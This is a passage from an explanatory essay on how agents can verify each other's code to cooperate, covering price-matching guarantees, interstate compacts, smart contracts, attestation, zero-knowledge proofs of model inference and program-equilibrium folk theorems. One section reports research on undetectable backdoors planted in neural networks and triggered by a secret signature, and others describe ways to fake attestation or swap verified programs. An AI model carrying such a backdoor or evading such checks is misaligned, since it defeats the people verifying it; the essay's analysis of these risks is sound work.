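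The volunteered promises on the Dutch game show illustrate how a signal can stay informative when nobody acts on it. Someone who trusted only players who volunteered a promise would have trusted 33 of the 59 sharers (56%) and 12 of the 79 grabbers (15%). The ratio of those rates is 3.7, far better than the viewers managed and more than enough for Gauthier's argument. But the finalists' choices were unrelated to what their opponents had said, so a grabber gained nothing from a false promise. If finalists had started to share with anyone who volunteered a promise, every grabber would have had a reason to volunteer one too.

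## Which human arrangements work like readable code?

Ann can't show Ben her decision rule, but she can publish a new rule and give someone else the power to hold her to it. Ben then only has to read the text and judge whether it will bind her. Shops, companies and governments do this in several ways.

| | Who writes the rule | Who reads it | What it depends on | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
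| **Price-matching guarantee** | A shop | Customers and rival shops | A rival's advertised price | Customers, with help from courts |
| **Contract about contracts** | Each party | The other party and a judge | The text of the other contract | Courts |
| **Conditional law** | A legislature | Other legislatures | Which laws other states have passed | Officials and courts |
| **Conditional pledge** | An organiser | Possible contributors | How many others pledge | Whoever holds the money |
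| **Smart contract** | A programmer | Anyone | Data on a shared computer record | The computers that keep the record |

### Price-matching guarantees

Suppose Ann and Ben own the only two electronics shops in town, and cooperating means keeping prices high. If both keep prices high, they earn 2 each, and if both set low prices, they earn 0. If only Ben cuts his prices, he takes Ann's customers and earns 3 while she loses 1.

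Ann now puts up a sign promising to match any lower price. If Ben cuts his prices, her customers demand the same discount from her and have no reason to leave. Both shops end up with low prices and earn 0, so Ben does better to keep his prices high and earn 2. If he puts up the same sign, Ann also does better to keep her prices high. *Practices That (Credibly) Facilitate Oligopoly Coordination* (Salop, 1982) analyses how clauses like this can help competitors keep prices up.

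Courts generally refuse to enforce an agreement between competitors to fix prices, but they will enforce a shop's promise to its customers. Customers who want the discount have to tell Ann what Ben is charging, so they monitor and enforce an arrangement that costs them money.

A price-matching guarantee deters undercutting only if enough customers claim the discount. Suppose Ben gets a payoff of 2 from keeping his prices high, while his payoff from undercutting Ann falls steadily from 3, if none of her customers claim the discount, to 0, if all of them do. He then keeps his prices high only if more than a third of her customers would claim it.

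Shell petrol stations in Germany introduced a price-matching guarantee for loyalty card holders on 27 May 2015. Cabral, Duerr and colleagues report in *Price Matching Guarantees and Collusion* that in the following weeks stations repeatedly tried to raise prices together, typically by 3 cents at around noon. They argue that the timing was not a coincidence and test a model in which the guarantee makes such coordination possible.

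Guarantees can have innocent uses too. *Price–matching Guarantees in the Age of Algorithms* explains that they reassure customers who don't want to keep searching for a better price. Juan Mañez studied a guarantee that the British supermarket chain Tesco introduced in 1996 and concluded that Tesco used it mainly to advertise prices that really were low. The German case is good evidence that a guarantee can help raise prices, but it doesn't show that guarantees usually do.

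### Contracts that refer to other contracts

A price-matching guarantee responds to what the other firm does. Peters and Szentes (2009), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, point out that such promises can be ambiguous or contradictory when both firms make them. If each firm promises to charge a high price only if the other does, the promises are consistent with both charging high prices and with both charging low prices, as with van der Hoek and colleagues' conditional strategies. If each promises to charge strictly less than the other, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. Real guarantees mostly avoid these problems by referring to the price a rival advertises, not the price it charges after applying its own guarantee.

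Peters and Szentes study contracts that respond to the text of other contracts, starting with an example from American tax law. Pennsylvania exempts people who work there but live in another state if that state has a "reciprocal" agreement with Pennsylvania. It isn't obvious what "reciprocal" should mean. If Ohio exempted Pennsylvanians unconditionally, Pennsylvania could tax Ohioans and lose nothing, so Ohio's law has to be conditional too. But if each law exempts residents of states with a reciprocal law, the definition is circular. Spelled out, each law exempts residents of any state that exempts residents of any state that exempts residents of any state, and so on without end.

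Their solution gives every possible text a Gödel number and works much like the quining trick that lets CliqueBot recognise its own code.

1. Write a template with a blank, x: "Cooperate if the other contract is text number x with x written in its blank. Otherwise defect."
2. The template is itself a text, so it has a number. Suppose the number is 5,000.
3. Write 5,000 in the blank. The contract now requires the other contract to be text number 5,000 with 5,000 in its blank, which is exactly what this contract is.

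The contract then works like CliqueBot, and Ann's copy gives a definite answer even if Ben signs nonsense. The text is finite, so a judge can apply it.

Peters and Szentes prove that players using contracts of this kind can sustain any combination of non-random moves that gives each player at least the payoff they could guarantee themselves. The result is weaker when players have private information. A central planner could then arrange some outcomes that the contracts can't sustain, partly because a player's choice of contract may reveal some of that information.

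Celik and Peters note in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* that other researchers have avoided the circle by limiting which contracts the players may write. Peters and Szentes object that reciprocity is hardly a surprising equilibrium if the only conditional contract available is called "reciprocal".

Their contracts can even depend on the other contract's meaning instead of its wording, which would solve CliqueBot's problem with extra spaces. But, as with programs, no procedure can check meaning in every case, so a judge couldn't always apply such a contract. The contracts in their proof only require comparing texts.

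### A law that waits for other laws

In 2001 the law scholars Akhil Reed Amar and Vikram David Amar sketched a state law for choosing the American president. Ballotpedia's *National Popular Vote Interstate Compact* quotes a version in which a state would support the winner of the national popular vote "if and only if other states" with enough electors did the same. Most states give all their electors to the candidate who wins the state. A state that changed alone might give its electors to a candidate its own voters had rejected, while every other state carried on as before.

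The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, which campaigners launched in 2006, removes that risk. Each legislature passes the same text (see the New York State Senate's *Adoption and text of compact*), and the compact takes effect only when its members together have a majority of the electoral votes, 270 of 538.

1. Other states must have enacted the compact "in substantially the same form". An extra space therefore does no harm, but somebody has to decide which differences are substantial.
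2. The compact governs an election only if its members have a majority on 20 July of that year.
3. Election officials in each member state add up the votes from all the states and appoint the electors of the candidate with the highest total. They must accept another state's official count as final if it arrives on time.
4. A state can withdraw, but if it does so in the last six months of a president's term, the withdrawal takes effect only after the next president or vice president has qualified.

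A presidential term ends on 20 January, so the six months begin on 20 July. Members find out whether the compact applies on the same date that it becomes too late to leave. The rule is meant to make the laws as fixed as the programs in a program game. No court has yet had to decide whether the rule would stop a state from leaving in August.

Virginia joined the compact in April 2026, bringing membership to 18 states and the District of Columbia, with 222 electoral votes, according to NPR's *Virginia joins a national effort* (2026). The compact needs 48 more. NPR's *An effort to circumvent the Electoral College may be within reach* (2026) reports that Democrats will fully control five states that could join after the November 2026 elections. Pennsylvania has 19 votes, Michigan 15, Arizona 11, Wisconsin 10 and Nevada 6. If no other state joins, the compact needs Pennsylvania, Michigan and any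 two of the other three.

All five are swing states, which get most of the attention in presidential campaigns. They would lose this advantage once the compact took effect, whether or not they had joined. Joining therefore takes away a swing state's influence only if the compact needs that state's votes to take effect, as it would for each of the last few members. Votebeat's *Democrats are within reach of neutering the Electoral College* (2026) reports that an earlier Democratic governor of Nevada vetoed the compact to protect the state's influence.

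### Pledges that need other pledges

Suppose ten neighbours can each pay 1 to give each of the other nine a benefit of a third. If everybody pays, each comes out 2 ahead. But each would gain 1 by not paying, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players.

An organiser now circulates a pledge to pay that binds only if all ten sign. Signing can't hurt anyone, because a neighbour who signs pays nothing unless the other nine have signed too. If they have, the last signature raises everyone's payoff from 0 to 2. But one stubborn neighbour can block the plan.

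Lowering the threshold to seven solves that problem, but everybody would now prefer to be one of the three who stay out. Once seven people have signed, each of them receives 2 from the other six and pays 1, for a net gain of 1, while the three who stayed out get 2.33. None of the three wants to join, and none of the seven wants to leave, because the plan would then collapse.

Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter use conditional pledges, charging supporters only if a project reaches its target. Mark Bagnoli and Michael McKee tested this idea in a laboratory in 1991. They returned contributions if a group failed to raise enough, and groups usually reached the target.

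In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked people to write conditional rules themselves. They put 44 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. A token was worth 1 to a student who kept it, while a contributed token was worth 0.4 to every member of the group, including the giver. Each student chose a fixed contribution and filled in a table of what they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three. The researchers then picked one student in each group at random and applied that student's table to the fixed contributions of the others.

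Only one table per group took effect, so the tables couldn't depend on each other. The others' contributions were already fixed, so a student whose table applied lost 0.6 for every token they contributed. Half of the students still wrote tables that gave more when others gave more. About 30% wrote zero throughout, and 14% wrote tables that gave more up to a point and then less.

So half of the students were willing to bind themselves to a rule like CopyBot's, though on average they gave somewhat less than the others had. The neighbours' pledge doesn't depend on this goodwill, because even a selfish person has a reason to sign when all ten signatures are needed.

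### Companies that read each other's bylaws

Duclaux and colleagues say that company bylaws and government constitutions could serve as programs. Critch and colleagues describe how two institutions might then cooperate the way two copies of DupocBot do.

1. Each institution adopts policies, and trains its staff, so that it will cooperate once it concludes that the other will.
2. Each sends inspectors to examine the other's policies, culture and staff, and they write up what they find.
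3. Both sign a "cooperative affidavit", which predicts that they will cooperate and has the inspection records attached.
4. Members of both institutions read it, conclude that the other will cooperate, and so cooperate themselves.

The prediction comes true because people believe it. The affidavit isn't a contract and adds no enforcement. Critch and colleagues also warn that two institutions could start to defect once they understand each other, if both cooperate by default but defect when sure the other will defect, as CupodBot does. The researchers advise such institutions to change their policies before becoming more open.

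The argument assumes that each institution can see how the other really operates, but bylaws reveal much less than that. Suppose Ben's company has a bylaw that requires it to cooperate with any company that has the same bylaw, "unless circumstances make this unreasonable". Two lawyers can disagree about what is unreasonable, whereas a computer runs the same code the same way every time. Ben's directors choose which reading to follow, and they can do so after Ann's inspectors have left. They may also be able to amend the bylaw. So Ben's company can defect in ways that Ann's can't detect in advance, and if it can always do this, neither company cooperates in equilibrium.

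The affidavit also doesn't change the payoffs. Even if Ben's directors are certain that Ann's company will cooperate, they would still gain 1 by defecting, and unlike DupocBot, they can ignore their own rules. Their shareholders could perhaps sue them, but have little reason to because they share the gain. Ann's company would usually need its own contract with Ben's company to have a good claim in court.

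### Trusting the judge instead

If Ann and Ben have a contract, a court can make Ben pay damages for defecting. Damages of 3, the amount Ann loses if he defects, deter him if he thinks there is more than a one-third chance he will have to pay. Peters and Szentes also assume a legal system that provides redress when somebody breaks a contract.

Ann now has to predict the judge instead of what Ben would do if left to himself, which is often easier. A judge normally gains nothing from either outcome, gives reasons in public and can be overruled on appeal. Years of decisions show how courts read similar words, and even strangers can rely on them. Where courts are corrupt, slow or too expensive to use, a written rule gives Ann little more than a promise would.

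Enforcement of the popular vote compact is less predictable. The US Constitution forbids states to make compacts with each other without Congress's consent, although the Supreme Court decided in 1893 that only compacts that undermine federal supremacy need it. Opponents also argue that states can't appoint electors based on votes cast elsewhere. Josh Douglas, an election law professor, told Votebeat that the question was a close call and would probably reach the Supreme Court.

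The members would also have to trust each other's vote counts. Norman Miller, a professor of constitutional law, told NPR that relying on 51 separate election administrations would create distrust. John Koza, who chairs the group behind the compact, replied that every state already certifies its count, so officials only have to add up the certified counts.

### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that carries out an agreement automatically. It usually runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and check. Anyone can inspect the program, and one smart contract can check another's code before dealing with it, so a programmer could write a working CliqueBot.

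Suppose Ann and Ben each own a digital token that is worth 1 to its owner and 3 to the other. They use a smart contract that swaps the tokens if both arrive by Friday and otherwise returns any it received. Neither can lose a token without getting the other's, and they don't need a judge to enforce the swap.

The program can enforce an agreement only over what it controls, such as tokens the players have already deposited. It can't make Ann help with Ben's harvest, or detect on its own whether she turned up. Somebody has to report that to the blockchain, and Ann and Ben have to trust whoever does. Some smart contracts also let their creators replace the code later.

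A program also follows its code when the code is wrong. The DAO was an investment fund run by smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2016 an attacker used a flaw in it to divert about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth around $50 million. The code had allowed the transfers, but most of the people who ran Ethereum's computers agreed to alter the shared record so investors could get their money back. A minority refused and kept using the original record as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

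## How can an agent know that the code it reads is the code that will run?

Many computers run each smart contract and compare the results, so anyone can check which code produced them. Most other programs run on a machine that only their owner controls. Suppose Ann shows Ben the text of FairBot while her machine runs DefectBot. Ben's FairBot reads that text, proves that the program will cooperate, and so cooperates. The proof is correct, but Ann isn't running the program it describes, so she gets 3 and Ben gets −1.

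Before relying on what he reads, Ben needs to know:

1. whether this code will run,
2. whether it will stay the same until it makes its move, and
3. what it will do.

### A machine that both players trust

In Tennenholtz's model, both programs run on a shared computer. Ben's program reads the same file that the computer runs for Ann, so she can't show one program and run another. She also can't edit the file after submitting it.

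Strangers could hire a company to provide such a computer. Each sends the company a program. The company gives each program the other's text, runs both and makes the payments that their moves require. This costs little more than running the programs, but Ann and Ben have to trust the company. Ann would gain 1 if an employee secretly replaced her program with DefectBot, so she could offer the employee a bribe of up to 1, which might be hard to refuse if the payoffs were in millions of dollars.

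With two companies, only one has to be honest. Each runs the programs and records its computer's state after every step. If they report different results, a referee compares the two records at the halfway point, then halfway through the part that contains the first difference, and so on. In a computation with a billion steps, about 30 comparisons locate the first step on which the companies disagree. The referee then reruns that step to find out which company is wrong. Computer scientists call this refereed delegation.

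### Hashes

Ann and Ben can do part of this without a third party with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short number called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash.

1. Ann and Ben each write a program, add some random characters as a comment, and send the other its hash.
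2. Once both hashes have arrived, they exchange the full texts.
3. Each hashes the text they received and checks that it matches.

Neither can now rewrite their program after reading the other's. The random characters stop Ben from hashing well-known programs such as CliqueBot and looking for a match before he commits to his own program. This takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary laptop.

A matching hash proves that Ann has not changed the text, but her machine could still run something else. Ben can check this afterwards by running her program himself and comparing its output with the move she made. Suppose each player leaves a deposit of 10, which they lose if a check exposes a swap. Ann gains 1 by swapping FairBot for DefectBot, so she loses on average if Ben checks more than one game in ten.

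Rerunning a program works as a check only if the program gives the same result every time. Many large programs don't, because computers round fractions as they add them. On most machines, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives a slightly different total depending on which two are added first. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains that a large language model's results vary in this way with the software and the number of requests the machine handles at once. A tiny difference can change one word, which may change every later word. *DiFR* (2025) develops checks that tolerate such differences, but the checker must have the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

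### Secure hardware

Some processors can protect a running program from the machine's owner. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes their two main features as isolation and remote attestation. Isolation keeps other software, including the operating system, from reading or changing the program. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere find out what code the processor loaded.

1. When Ann's program starts, the processor computes a hash of everything it loads.
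2. Ben sends a new random number, so that Ann can't reuse an old report.
3. The processor signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that its manufacturer has certified.
4. Ben checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program he has examined.

This usually slows the program very little. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that language models ran only about 1–3% slower with protection on in a well-configured system, but 30–40% slower with standard software. Both work for Confidential.ai, which likely has an interest in the result. But in *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) of ETH Zurich also found a small slowdown, 4–8%, on an earlier generation of chips.

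Neither group tested whether the protection works. Ben has to trust the manufacturer to guard its keys and to have made no serious mistakes in the chip. He also has to check that the program doesn't fetch further instructions after it starts, because the report covers only what the processor loaded at launch.

A bigger problem is that these processors were designed with software attacks in mind. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that they are not by design secure against someone with physical access. Researchers have extracted signing keys from fully updated Intel machines and used them to run work on unprotected graphics processors that still passed NVIDIA's attestation. If the machine is in Ann's house, she has physical access, and she is the person Ben needs protection from. A guarded data centre would be safer, but Ben would have to trust the guards.

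### Proving that a program produced an output

A zero-knowledge proof of computation lets Ben check Ann's move without trusting her, a chip manufacturer or a hired company. "Zero-knowledge" means the proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true, so Ann could keep parts of her program secret.

1. Ann publishes a hash of her program.
2. Her machine runs the program on Ben's text and records the intermediate results.
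3. Proving software expresses the program's rules as equations that all hold only if every step is correct.
4. It encodes the record so that even one wrong step would almost certainly show up when a checker tests a few random points.
5. Whoever makes the payments checks the proof and rejects any move that doesn't have a valid one.

The proof must specify the input as well as the program. Otherwise Ann could run a genuine FairBot on the text of DefectBot and get a valid proof that FairBot defected. The proof must also fix any random numbers. If Ann's program cooperates 90% of the time, she could keep running it until it defects, which would take ten attempts on average. Solberg's system prevents this by seeding the random numbers with a value that the machine's owner doesn't choose.

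Such proofs used to be too slow to be practical for large programs. *DiFR* cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds to prove each token (a word or part of a word) from a language model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from a model with 400 billion parameters. At the speed reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve does the same in about 9 seconds.

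| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| **Parameters in the largest model** | 32 billion | 400 billion, of which 17 billion are active per token |
| **Longest text** | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| **Tokens per second on one graphics processor** | 44 | 110 |
| **Proving time compared with running the model** | 41–50 times | 72–94 times |
| **Size of a proof** | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens |
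| **Time to check it on one processor core** | 19 seconds | 21 seconds |
| **Hides the model's weights** | No | Yes |

Solberg estimates that a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, each proof at FlashProve's default setting checks only one output token, which is less than the table may suggest. Both systems avoid the rounding problem by replacing the model with a version that uses whole numbers. The most likely next token is the same in Solberg's version as in the original only 86.3% of the time. A proof about the whole-number version therefore reveals little about what the original would do, so Ann would have to play with the whole-number version. These problems don't matter for a program as short as CliqueBot, which has far fewer steps to prove.

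Checking a sample of the steps takes much less computation than proving all of them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses a tree of hashes to commit to all of a neural network's intermediate values, then reveals only a few of them to the checker. Committing to the values took 5.8 milliseconds, while an earlier system took 388 seconds to produce a full proof. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also proposes random checks. If half of the computation is wrong, ten checks have less than a one in a thousand chance of missing it.

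This works well against a company that secretly runs a cheaper model, because nearly everything it computes will be wrong. It is much less useful to Ben, because Ann can turn cooperation into defection by falsifying a single step, such as the result of a comparison. One of Song's standard settings uses 315 random checks. If Ann's program has a million steps, that many checks would find the false one about once in 3,200 games.

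### Thompson's compiler

Attestation and proofs of computation identify the compiled program, but Ben has probably read the source code. The compiler can add something that isn't in the source.

Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, showed how in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Compilers are programs too, and programmers usually compile a new version with the old one. Thompson used this to hide a back door:

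1. He changed the compiler's source code so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password.
2. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed, so he made a second change. Whenever the compiler compiled a compiler, it added both changes to the result.
3. He compiled this source once, installed the result, and restored the original source.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, but the installed compiler still adds the secret password to every login program it compiles, and adds both changes to every new compiler. The trick relies on the same kind of self-reproducing code that lets CliqueBot recognise its own text.

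A compiler could also recognise FairBot and turn it into DefectBot. If Ben uses Ann's compiler on her source to find out what hash the secure processor should report, he will produce the same DefectBot, and the hashes will match. Thompson suggested that it may be "more important to trust the people who wrote the software".

David Wheeler's 2009 doctoral dissertation describes a partial remedy. Ben compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source again. If nobody has tampered with the suspect compiler, this should reproduce it bit for bit. Ben still has to trust that the second compiler doesn't contain the same hidden trick, but it is much less likely to.

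FlashProve has a related weakness. Its developers proved the method sound in the proof language Lean, and wrote a slow checker in Lean and a fast one in C++. Help Net Security reports that the two checkers agreed on every test proof, but Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system.

### Deciding what a program will do

Even if Ben knows exactly which program will run, he still has to work out what it will do. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, limits how far he can automate this. If a property depends only on a program's behaviour, as cooperating with FairBot does, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, as would a procedure that could always tell whether two programs are equivalent.

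The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every program, but many programs are easy to judge, such as CooperateBot, which always cooperates. Ben's program can also give up on hard cases, as DupocBot does when it defects because it can't find a short proof. And players can agree to use only programs that are easy to check. Tennenholtz's language has no loops, so every program finishes, and Ben can run Ann's program to find out what it will do against his. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* allows programs of any kind but reduces a player's payoff according to the computing time used, which gives players a reason to keep their programs quick.

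Ann wants Ben's program to recognise that hers will cooperate, so she has good reason to make her program easy to check. In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University proposed a way to do this, which they named proof-carrying code.

1. Ben publishes a rule that Ann's program must satisfy, such as "cooperate with my program".
2. Ann writes a program and a formal proof that it satisfies the rule, and sends him both.
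3. Ben's computer works out from her program what the proof has to establish, and checks it line by line.
4. If the proof is valid, he accepts the program.

Ann has to find a proof that the program satisfies the rule, which is hard, but Ben only has to check it. If somebody alters the program on the way, either the proof fails or the altered program still satisfies the rule. If the proof is about the machine code itself, Ben doesn't have to trust the compiler, though he still has to trust his proof checker and the processor.

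Necula and Lee tried the method on small programs that sort network traffic. Their rule was modest, mainly that a program must never access memory it has no right to use. Checking each proof took 1–3 milliseconds.

Proofs about larger programs take much more work. In 2009 a team in Australia announced a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The code was about 8,700 lines long, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years, including time spent developing tools. Software can now do some of this work. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues used an automated pipeline to write proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs. But a mathematical theory is easier to define precisely than a working system, and the proofs for FlashProve don't cover the software that produces its proofs.

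### Why neural networks are harder

Suppose Ann submits a neural network. Ben can copy its weights, and if he also uses the same arithmetic and random numbers, he can run it exactly as she would. But it is hard for him to know how the network would respond to something he hasn't tried.

Reading a model's weights helps little, because they are billions of numbers with no comments or variable names. Levine writes that even the engineers who design these systems often can't follow their reasoning except through the chain of thought, the text a model produces while working on a problem. Newer models are increasingly able to reason without producing this text. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced some of the internal steps behind a language model's answers, but reported that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

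Testing covers only the inputs somebody thinks of. A network with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten tokens. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the person who trains a network can plant a back door that no feasible amount of testing will find. The network behaves normally unless the input contains a secret signature. For one simple type of network, even a person who examines the weights can't detect the back door. If Ann can send her network a message after Ben has tested it, she could include such a signature to make the network defect.

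Formal methods are still far from proving that a language model will cooperate with Ben's program. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved some properties of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with only 300 neurons, and showed that this kind of problem is NP-complete. Later tools can handle much larger networks, but they mostly prove narrow claims, such as that no tiny change to a particular picture will alter how the network labels it.

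Ann could avoid the problem by having her network write a short, ordinary program and submitting that instead. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) contrasts opaque weights with such code, which people can inspect, test and sometimes formally verify. Ben then doesn't need to understand the network, as long as the short program alone determines Ann's move.

### Who controls the move?

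In a program game, the rules turn each program's output directly into a move. Outside such a game, Ann could run FairBot, send Ben a valid proof that it cooperated, and then act on the output of a different program. Song states this limitation explicitly for FlashProve-Next, whose proofs establish that the provider has a record of a correct computation but not which machine did what. If Ann can always override the verified program and defect without Ben noticing in time, neither player cooperates in equilibrium.

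Ann can prevent this by giving up control of the payment. When her program starts on a secure processor, it creates a secret key that never leaves the protected memory. The attestation report includes the matching public key, and Ann moves her money into an account that accepts only instructions signed with the secret key. From then on, only the program can spend the money. Ann can still switch off the machine, so the players need a rule for what happens if no move arrives, such as the loss of a deposit.

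The account protects Ben only in one transaction. Ann may be running other programs, and one of them could undo the benefit he receives or cheat him tomorrow under another name. To rule that out, Ben would need to know about every program she runs. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting about verifying AI development, lists analog sensors, secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs among the methods participants discussed. A sensor that measured a building's electricity use might reveal that its owner was running more machines than declared, but not what those machines were doing.

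## Does reading code always lead to cooperation?

Suppose Ann and Ben can verify that each program reads exactly the code that will run. They can now cooperate, but nothing forces them to. Two DefectBots are still in equilibrium, and so are programs under which Ann does most of the cooperating and Ben gets most of the benefit. Tennenholtz worked out which payoffs programs can sustain in equilibrium.

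### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems, because the original one, about repeated games, was common knowledge among them before anybody published it. Tennenholtz's version depends on each player's security level, the lowest payoff that the other player can hold them to. For Ann it is

$$v_1 = \min_{\sigma_2} \max_{s_1} U_1(s_1, \sigma_2).$$

Here σ₂ is a mixed strategy for Ben, meaning the probabilities with which he chooses his moves, and s₁ is Ann's best reply to it. In the prisoner's dilemma her security level is 0, because Ben can defect, and her best reply is then to defect too.

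Tennenholtz's programs output probabilities instead of a definite move, such as "cooperate with probability 0.4". The two moves are then independent random draws. His theorem is that programs can sustain a pair of payoffs in equilibrium if and only if

- some pair of mixed strategies, with independent draws, gives the players those payoffs on average, and
- neither player gets less than their security level.

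The proof extends CliqueBot, the program that cooperates only with its exact copy. Pick any pair of mixed strategies that meets both conditions. Both players submit the same text, which works as follows:

1. Find out whether this copy is playing for Ann or for Ben.
2. If the other program's text is identical, use that player's part of the chosen pair.
3. Otherwise, use the mixed strategy that holds the other player to their security level.

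A player who submits a different program gets at most their security level, so neither player gains by switching. With more players, each program checks the others in turn, and if one has a different text, the rest jointly punish the player who submitted it. In a two-player game, a player can always guarantee their security level with a program that ignores its input and plays a suitable mixed strategy, so no equilibrium gives either player less.

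If Ann cooperates with probability p and Ben with probability q, she gets 3q − p and he gets 3p − q. Both payoffs are at least 0 as long as each player cooperates at least a third as often as the other. Every such combination is a program equilibrium.

| Ann cooperates | Ben cooperates | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always** | Always | 2 | 2 |
| **Always** | 40% of the time | 0.2 | 2.6 |
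| **Always** | A third of the time | 0 | 2.67 |
| **10% of the time** | 10% of the time | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Never** | Never | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, Ann gets a thirteenth of what Ben gets, but she can't do better, because any other program text would give her 0 or less. In the fourth row, both players miss out on most of what they could have had.

Programs can even sustain outcomes that are worse for both players than the base game's only equilibrium. Suppose Ann and Ben have a third option, vandalism, which lowers the vandal's payoff by 1 and the victim's by 4. Defecting always gives a player 1 more than vandalising, so without code both would defect and get 0. But vandalism lowers each player's security level to −4. Ann and Ben could each submit a program that vandalises half the time against its own copy and all the time against anything else. Each would average −2.5, and neither could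 gain by switching programs, because a player who switched would get at most −4.

### A theorem with shared lotteries

Tennenholtz's theorem leaves out payoffs that players can reach only by coordinating their random choices. This omission makes no difference in Ann and Ben's prisoner's dilemma. A shared lottery with a 40% chance of mutual cooperation and a 60% chance that Ann cooperates alone would give Ann 0.2 and Ben 2.6, the same payoffs as in the table's second row.

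Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give an example where it does matter.

| | Second player fights | Second player gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **First player fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **First player gives way** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

If the players randomize independently, the best equal payoff is about 3.1 each, which they get when each chooses to fight 62.5% of the time. If they could toss a coin to decide who fights and who gives way, each would average 5.

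Two players can choose at random who gives way, even without a coin they both trust. In the model of Kalai and colleagues, each player chooses a commitment device, such as a program, a contract or a lawyer, which picks the player's move in response to the other player's device. Suppose each player chooses at random between two devices, labelled 0 and 1. If the labels match, the first player's device fights and the second player's gives way. If they differ, the roles are reversed. Neither player can bias the result, because the other's random label matches any given label half the time. The player whose device gives way gets 0 and would get 2 by fighting, but has already committed. A player who chooses any other kind of device faces one that fights, and so gets at most 2.

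Kalai and colleagues prove that every two-player game has a single set of devices that can sustain any payoffs the players could reach with a shared lottery, provided each gets at least their security level. Critch and colleagues point out that the programs in Tennenholtz's theorem randomise while they run, whereas these devices are deterministic and the players randomise when choosing among them.

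This creates a difficulty when the punishment has to be unpredictable. If Ann must vary her punishment to keep Ben's payoff low, she has to pick it when she picks her device, and Ben's device might read her choice. One solution is for her device to also punish any device that responds to that choice.

The commitments are voluntary as well. Either player can choose a move in the original game without using a device, and the other player's device can't see that move. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a divorcing couple who can be cooperative or aggressive, and whose payoffs resemble those of a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can go without a lawyer, hire a tough one who is always aggressive, or hire a flexible one who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse than any alternative and sometimes better.

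CliqueBot does not have this advantage in the program game, because some of the allowed programs treat DefectBot better than CliqueBot. The couple can rely on flexible lawyers only because they cannot hire a lawyer who treats inflexible lawyers better than flexible ones. Limiting the available devices can therefore favour a good equilibrium, but the full theorem needs a much richer set of devices, which brings back the bad equilibria.

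### Programs written for different equilibria

Each folk theorem describes what happens if the players have settled on the same equilibrium. Suppose instead that they write their programs separately, one aiming for the equal outcome and the other for the outcome that favours Ben.

| | Ben submits the equal program | Ben submits the program that favours him |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann submits the equal program** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
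| **Ann submits the program that favours Ben** | 0, 0 | 0.2, 2.6 |

Two programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves both defect if their texts differ. In a symmetric game, the equal outcome is the obvious choice, and programs such as FairBot can reach it even with different texts. But many games have no obvious choice. Suppose Ann's cooperation is worth 9 to Ben, his is worth 3 to her, and each loses 1 by cooperating. If both always cooperate, she gets 2 and he gets 8. If he always cooperates but she does so only 40% of the time, both get 2.6. One programmer might reasonably want the largest total and the other equal payoffs, but if each program accepts only its own programmer's choice, both will defect and get 0.

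Ann could write a flexible program that accepts any terms giving her more than 0. This avoids a clash, but if Ben expects it, he will offer her as little as possible.

The same thing happens if Ann reads Ben's program before she writes her own. Suppose his program cooperates 40% of the time with a program that always cooperates, and defects against everything else. Her best reply is a program that always cooperates, which gives her an average payoff of 0.2. Ben sets the terms because he committed first, even though Ann has more information. Kalai and colleagues credit Thomas Schelling with observing in the 1950s that players can gain by binding themselves.

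Each player therefore has a reason to commit early, before thinking carefully about what the other will do. Daniel Kokotajlo described this in 2019 as the commitment races problem. If both players rush to make demands without seeing the other's, the demands may be incompatible. In Tennenholtz's model, neither player can win this race because both commit before seeing the other's program, but each must still guess how much the other will demand.

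### Threats

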